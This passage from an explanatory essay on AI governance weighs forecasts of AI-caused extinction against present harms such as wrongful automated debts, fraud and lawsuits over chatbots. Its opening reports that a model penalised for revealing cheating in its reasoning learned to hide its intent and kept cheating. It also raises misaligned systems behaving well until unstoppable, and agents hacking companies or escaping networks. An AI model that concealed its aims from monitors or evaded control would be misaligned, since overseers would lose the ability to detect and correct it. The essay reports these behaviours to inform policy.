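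The calculation also assumes that small failures have the same cause as the large one, as they did at Davis-Besse and Three Mile Island. That assumption might fail if a misaligned AI system behaved well until it could no longer be stopped. The failures that people caught and corrected would then come mostly from systems that were bad at hiding their aims. Correction could also make hiding more common. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (Baker et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI researchers penalized a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. The model learned to hide its intentions and kept cheating.

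Flaws can also be found before an accident. A 1975 study for the NRC calculated that small leaks and human error were major sources of danger in a nuclear plant, while the rules then focused on the sudden break of a large pipe. The study had little influence until the accident at Three Mile Island made its warning credible. To prevent an AI failure that no one would survive, governments would have to act on such a study without waiting for an accident.

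### When people do not trust the regulator

Even a survivable failure may not lead to correction if people distrust those responsible for the changes. In 1982, voters in three counties near Three Mile Island opposed restarting the undamaged reactor by about two to one. Distrust of the operator and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission was understandable, but it meant further evidence of safety was unlikely to satisfy many residents. A regulator in this position may keep a safe system closed, or it may stop trying to persuade the public and ignore its objections.

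Distrust can also stop a regulator from getting the power it needs. Bullock called the Great American AI Act, an earlier bill, the best federal framework proposed so far, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it would override so many state laws. People who doubt that federal officials will enforce their own rules have good reason to keep the state ones. The three newer bills would leave stronger state laws in place, so these people should find the bills easier to accept, but companies may object to following several sets of rules.

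Private evaluators do not fully solve the problem, because the public has to trust them too. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role at OpenAI looks much like contract work, and he cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly refused, which is some evidence of its independence. But if an evaluator clears a model after the company has removed most of the evidence from its report, a suspicious reader cannot tell whether the model is safe or the evaluator was too friendly with the company.

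## How existential risk compares with specific harms

Even a trusted regulator has limited money and staff, so it must decide which AI failures to work on first. Some failures already hurt identifiable people. An existential catastrophe may never happen, but it would be worse than all of those harms together.

### Harms that already have victims

Wrongful automated decisions are the best documented of the specific harms. Official inquiries established what went wrong in Robodebt, which left about 433,000 people with unlawful debts, and in the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, which has 43,753 recognized victims. Nobody has a worldwide count, partly because people often do not know that a decision about them was automated.

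Fraud losses are large, but AI's share of them is unclear. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) cites FBI figures showing that Americans reported losing nearly $21 billion to cyber-enabled crime in 2025, up from $10.3 billion in 2022. These figures include crimes that didn't involve AI and exclude unreported losses. The institute asked a panel of AI experts to forecast the figure for 2031. Their median forecast was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. The $24 billion difference is a rough forecast of how much more fraud victims might lose in a year if AI progresses faster.

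The evidence about chatbot users consists largely of allegations. Earlier in 2026, Kentucky sued the company behind Character.AI in what Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) describes as the first state action against an AI chatbot. On June 1, Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026), the Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of concealing serious risks and suppressing internal safety warnings.

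Eight more states sued OpenAI in October. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), they allege that ChatGPT gives dangerous medical advice, encourages paranoia and coaches people to kill themselves or hurt others. Arizona also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes discourages teenagers from telling their parents what they have told it. OpenAI says it has built protections for children and will keep improving them. OpenAI introduced a version for teenagers in August, so all the allegations may concern older versions. However, the watchdog group Common Sense Media found in October that some of the new protections did not work as intended.

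Nobody can tell from the lawsuits how many people ChatGPT has harmed. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of its weekly users, more than a million people at the time, had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning. Many of them would have been in distress without a chatbot, and ChatGPT may have helped some of them. In an individual case, though, a court can read the messages and hear from the family.

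Idaho's complaint goes further and lists "a plausible threat of civilizational collapse" among the harms to the public. A court can compensate a bereaved family, but it is hard to see what evidence it could use to measure damages for a collapse that has not happened.

### What forecasters say about catastrophe

There are no past cases to count, so estimates of existential risk come from asking people. AI Impacts ran the largest survey in late 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports the answers of 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. Of these, 1,321 gave a probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. The median was 5%, but a minority gave very high figures, which raised the mean to 16.2%. The organizers surveyed researchers again in 2024 but had not published the results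 by October 2025, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 89 experts on various risks and 80 superforecasters, people with an unusually good record of predicting political and economic events. They spent months writing out their reasons and trying to persuade one another. The AI experts still put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the superforecasters put it at 0.38%, according to an account Hadshar wrote with the institute.

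Both groups gave higher odds to a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period. The median forecast was 12% among the experts and 2.13% among the superforecasters. The institute put a similar question to its newer panel between May 19 and June 10, 2026, and asked the experts to assume either slow or rapid progress in AI.

In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, gave his personal opinion that the chance of human extinction within ten years was more than 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) notes that other prominent figures had given similar estimates for years, including Geoffrey Hinton, who put the chance at 10% to 20%. Hubinger was worried about systems that might soon improve themselves. He called the risk from existing models "low", according to ZMINA's *Anthropic researcher puts risk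 of AI wiping out humanity at over 10%* (2026).

| Who and when | Method | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Survey, answered by 15% of those invited | Extinction or similar disempowerment, with no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| AI experts, 2022 | Tournament with discussion and rewards | Extinction by 2100 | Median 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | The same tournament | Extinction by 2100 | Median 0.38% |
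| AI experts, May to June 2026 | Repeated panel survey | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% with slow progress, 10% with rapid progress |
| Evan Hubinger, September 2026 | Personal opinion | Extinction within ten years | Over 10% |

### Why the estimates differ

The people in the table answered different questions. Permanent disempowerment could leave everybody alive, and a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity would leave more than seven billion survivors. The estimates also cover different periods, ten years for Hubinger's 10% and until 2100 for the tournament experts' 3%. If the risk is spread evenly, these are about 1% and 0.04% a year, so his annual estimate is about 25 times theirs, although the totals differ only about threefold.

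Wording affects risk estimates even when the outcome is the same. AI Impacts asked other researchers about extinction or disempowerment caused specifically by people's inability to control AI. Their median was 10%, double the median for AI advances in general. These medians are inconsistent as probabilities, because every catastrophe from uncontrolled AI is also a catastrophe from AI. Mentioning loss of control probably made a catastrophe easier to imagine. In a related study by Ezra Karger and colleagues, college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was asked, and were much lower when it included the odds of other rare events.

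The choice of participants also affects the result. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that attendees at an event on the subject at Harvard gave a median estimate of about 50% before it began, on a question adapted from the survey of researchers. For a 2023 project, the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 11 people worried about AI and 11 skeptics. According to the institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the skeptics at 0.12%.

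Individual opinions range even more widely. Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who put the risk of extinction at about 50%. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly put it at 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) contrasts Roman Yampolskiy's 99% with Yann LeCun's view that the chance is effectively zero. It also finds that many AI experts know little about the main ideas in AI safety. Researchers who know more about those ideas may give higher estimates because the arguments are good, or because people already convinced by them are the ones who study the ideas.

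Expectations about AI progress explain some of the disagreement. In the 2026 panel, assuming rapid progress raised the experts' estimate for 2100 fivefold. Rapid progress meant AI that could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks. Slow progress meant AI that was only a capable assistant, a scenario that already looks out of date after AI's mathematical discoveries in 2026.

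Different expectations about progress don't explain all of the disagreement, though. In a follow-up to the tournament, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 0.225% among superforecasters and 2% among experts. When told to assume that AI could replace human labor by 2070, the superforecasters put the chance of human extinction at 1% and the experts put it at 6%. This shared assumption narrowed the gap from about ninefold to sixfold, but most of the disagreement remained. The superforecasters' teams had argued, for instance, that millions of people live in remote places and that AI would have little reason to spend the considerable resources needed to kill them.

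### Why nobody can check the estimates

If a weather forecaster gives a 10% chance of rain on each of 100 days, we can check the forecasts by counting the wet days. Nobody can check an estimate of the chance of human extinction this way, because extinction has never happened and would leave no one to do the checking. Axios says there is no scientific way to determine the odds.

Waiting would help little in working out which forecast of extinction is right. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade, another gives 0.1%, and we initially think each is equally likely to be right. If humanity survives the decade, the first forecaster's chance of being right falls only from 50% to about 47%, because both considered survival likely.

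The tournament organizers tried to address this problem by rewarding people for predicting what the other forecasters would say. Those who did this best gave lower estimates of extinction, with medians of 0.24% among experts and 0.088% among superforecasters. But predicting other people's answers well doesn't show that a forecaster's own estimate is right, and superforecasters may be good at predicting one another because they are a small group who often discuss such questions.

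Another check is whether the tournament's short-term forecasts came true. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of 172 questions that had known answers. Both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which experts had given an 8.6% chance and superforecasters 2.3%. This is a good reason to doubt the superforecasters' expectations about AI. But over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate, and the more accurate forecasters were neither more nor less worried about long-term risks.

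Forecasts of smaller disasters will be easier to test. Experts in the 2026 panel gave a 62% chance, and superforecasters 70%, that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The two groups agreed far more closely than the tournament's groups did about extinction.

### The two kinds of harm side by side

The table below compares existential catastrophe and institutional breakdown with the three specific harms. For institutional breakdown, the closest available forecast is the 2026 panel's estimate of democratic backsliding (a slide towards authoritarian rule). The match is only partial because an authoritarian state can still have working tax offices and hospitals.

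| | Existential catastrophe | Institutional breakdown | Wrongful automated decisions | AI-enabled fraud | Harm to chatbot users (alleged) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severity | Extinction or permanent loss of humanity's prospects | Courts, elections or public services stop working | False debts and accusations, sometimes lost homes | Lost savings | Suicide, violence, paranoia, dangerous medical advice |
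| Probability | From 0.38% by 2100 to over 10% within a decade | About 25% that two more large democracies become authoritarian by 2040, if AI progress is rapid | Has already happened | Is happening now, on an uncertain scale | Courts must decide what ChatGPT caused |
| Quality of evidence | Arguments, experiments and opinions, but no past case | Past breakdowns, with little sign of AI as a cause | Inquiries and court rulings | Crime reports that mix AI with other methods | Legal complaints, which OpenAI disputes |
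| Who is harmed | Everyone, and future generations | A country's whole population | People who depend on a public agency | Anyone whom criminals can reach | Teenagers and vulnerable adults, according to the states |
| Reversibility | None | Possible, but may take decades | Agencies can repay money but not lost years | Victims sometimes recover money | Deaths are final; other harms may heal |
| Remedy | Prevention only | Reform, elections, outside help | Appeals, human review, compensation | Bank checks, refunds, prosecution | Damages and safer products |

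Human extinction is the worst outcome and has the weakest evidence. This is partly unavoidable, because frequent harms leave records and extinction would not. Requiring the same evidence for both will always put extinction last, even if the danger is real, but judging by severity alone will always put it first, however weak the case for it.

The remedies differ just as much. A state that wins its case against OpenAI can get money and changes to the product. Fortune reports that in August 2026 Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement with nearly every state and promised stronger protections for children on Facebook and Instagram. Nobody could collect damages after human extinction, so the threat of paying them gives a company little extra reason to avoid causing it.

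Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, tried to put familiar and catastrophic risks on one scale. In late 2025 they asked 272 experts to judge 24 risks, from discrimination to AI with dangerous capabilities. The experts saw one another's reasons and could change their answers over three rounds. They estimated that, without further precautions, the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 was 21.5% from dangerous capabilities and 12.8% from false information. If companies and governments took practical, affordable precautions, they put the chance from dangerous capabilities at 12%.

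The common scale is only partly helpful because "catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or damage to something like democracy. An expert who pictured a financial loss and one who pictured mass death could give the same answer, a problem Saeri and colleagues acknowledge. The figures also look high beside those of the 2026 panel, which gave at most a one-in-four chance that an event would kill 50 people or cost $100 billion by 2031.

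The clearest result is that the experts judged users and other members of the public to be the most vulnerable to nearly all the risks. They thought AI developers and governments were most responsible for preventing them. Extinction would kill the developers too, but a single company that slows down bears all the losses from doing so and gets only a tiny part of the benefit.

### The expected-value argument

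People who put extinction first usually argue by multiplying its probability by the number of people who would die. With eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of extinction equals 80 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance still equals 800,000. These figures are averages over two possible outcomes, one in which nobody dies and one in which all eight billion people do.

A government needs more than a large total to decide what to do, because no program can remove the whole risk. Suppose one program would certainly save 2,000 lives by making chatbots respond better to suicidal users. Another, for the same money, would cut the risk of extinction by a thousandth, for example from 1% to 0.999%. The last column of the table shows how many lives the second program would save on average.

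| Chance of extinction | Source | Expected deaths | Expected lives saved by the second program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Hubinger's minimum, within ten years | 800 million | 800,000 |
| 3% | Tournament experts, by 2100 | 240 million | 240,000 |
| 1% | Example | 80 million | 80,000 |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters, by 2100 | About 30 million | About 30,000 |
| 0.01% | Example | 800,000 | 800 |
| 0.0001% | Superforecasters, by 2030 | 8,000 | 8 |

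The second program is better than the chatbot program only if the chance of extinction is above 0.025%, and no one can measure whether the true figure is 1% or 0.01%. The ranking also depends on how much the money reduces the risk, which is equally uncertain. If the second program cut the risk by only one part in 100,000, it would save 800 expected lives at a 1% risk, fewer than the chatbot program.

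Bareis and colleagues object to this style of reasoning. They point out that risk analysts normally multiply the size of a loss by its probability, but that stories about AI causing extinction cannot be proved or disproved, only judged more or less plausible. Multiplying an invented probability by eight billion deaths makes a guess look like a measurement. Defenders of the argument can answer that ignoring the risk also relies on a guess, that its probability is close to zero. Governments have to make such guesses about nuclear war too. This is a fair reason to take the risk seriously, but not to trust any particular ranking.

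Counting deaths also leaves out most of the harm in the specific cases, including the harm to most of Robodebt's victims. One could count lost income and distress as well, but someone must then decide how many false accusations are as bad as one death. Many people would also object to trading one against the other. A family that the state has wrongly accused of fraud has a right to a correction, and does not lose that right because spending the money elsewhere might slightly reduce a danger to everyone.

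Counting future generations makes the difficulty more extreme. Bostrom calculated in 2013 that the Earth could support at least 10 quadrillion future lives. By that figure, cutting the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point would save 100 million expected lives, more than almost any program for people alive today could. Critics say this proves the method is flawed, because a tiny probability that no one can check can then outweigh any amount of visible suffering. Defenders can leave out future people and rely on the higher estimates of the risk, since a 1% chance of everyone dying is alarming enough, but that reply works only for people who accept an estimate of around 1%.

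Agreeing on the exact probability may matter less for some decisions. The tournament's experts and superforecasters gave probabilities of extinction from AI that differed about eightfold, yet both groups gave AI the largest share when asked how they would divide an extra $10,000 among existential risks. But the question compared AI with dangers such as nuclear war, and they could not choose to spend the money on fraud victims or benefit appeals.

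### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harm

AlgorithmWatch, a European group that monitors automated decision-making, argues that the AI industry benefits from talk of extinction. Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy*, starts with the tobacco companies, which from 1953 held off regulation by calling for more research into the harm their products did. He argues that AI companies have a new approach, which is to draw attention to enormous future dangers, making discrimination and deepfakes seem minor, and to suggest that only they can control AI.

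His main evidence is the sequence of events in 2023. In March, Elon Musk and other executives called for a pause in developing new models, but none of them paused. At the time, the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, which threatened the industry's profits. By September, the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, was repeating the warning about extinction and praising voluntary rules in the United States. She later pushed to weaken much of the act.

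This sequence is consistent with a deliberate strategy, but also with other explanations. Some executives may have believed the warning and kept building because their rivals did. Kayser-Bril doubts that they secretly agreed on a plan and thinks they more likely noticed how well the message worked. Concern about extinction has also led to proposals that the industry disliked. A 2024 California bill, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft, would have required safety tests and made companies liable for catastrophic harm. OpenAI and Meta opposed it, and the governor vetoed it.

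Motives do not settle whether a warning is true, either, since a company could profit from a correct one. Hubinger spoke out while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and some people dismissed his post as marketing.

Experiments provide better evidence about ordinary people. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025), participants in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about problems such as bias and misinformation, which remained their greater concern. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* reports that the study had 10,800 participants and argues that people who worry about one danger from AI tend to worry about others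 too.

This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim, that hearing about extinction makes the public forget everything else. But Hoes and Gilardi measured what people said soon after reading headlines, and people can take on one worry without dropping another, while a parliamentary committee has limited time to divide among issues. The experiments did not test whether years of such headlines change what newspapers cover, which bills legislators debate, or which research gets grants. Researchers could study this by comparing grants and hearings on present harms before and after the warnings of 2023.

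Extinction may not be a good subject for winning public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings about it have not produced a lasting public movement, partly because people avoid thinking about death and see no connection to their own lives. Concern rises more when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. After their paper appeared, a September 2026 post by Jacob Coxon, who was resigning from Anthropic, drew over 110 million views. The post shows that the subject can attract enormous attention, but not that the people who viewed it will act.

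The October lawsuits suggest that the two concerns can reinforce each other politically. In them, the states used the same consumer protection laws to complain about both children's safety and the agents that hacked other companies. If the states win access to OpenAI's internal records, the evidence could be useful to people with either concern.

### Safeguards that serve both aims, and where they compete

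Several safeguards work against both kinds of harm. An outside evaluator with access to a model before release can test whether it encourages suicide and whether it breaks into computers. A duty to report failures would help investigators whether the victim was a teenager or a software company. Saeri and colleagues note that a single model can help people carry out cyberattacks, spread false information and develop weapons, so better safeguards on that model can reduce several risks.

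People also need to be able to stop a system and reverse what it did. A benefits agency needs to be able to suspend a debt until a person has reviewed it, and a company running AI agents needs to be able to cut off their access at once and restore the servers they have changed. In both cases, someone outside the project needs the authority to take these steps.

Some safeguards work against only one kind of harm because the technologies differ. Laws on advanced AI usually apply to the largest models, whereas Robodebt used simple division by 26, which no test for dangerous capabilities would have flagged. A tribunal that hears benefit appeals can do nothing about an AI agent that escapes from a company's network. A government that funds only one of these safeguards leaves people unprotected from the other kind of harm.

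A measure that helps with one problem can make the other worse. If a company publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, outsiders can examine it for discrimination without asking permission. But nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to help people make weapons. Companies that read users' conversations to catch attackers may also learn about users' private medical or family problems, and a leak would harm those users.

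Money and expertise are limited too. A researcher who spends a year studying how models might deceive their developers cannot spend it auditing welfare algorithms, and a legislature that debates one bill has less time for another. No one can measure the number that would settle which problem should come first, so governments could fund work on each separately. Agencies that automate benefit decisions could use their own budgets to fund appeals, and fees on the companies that build the most advanced models could fund testing of those models.
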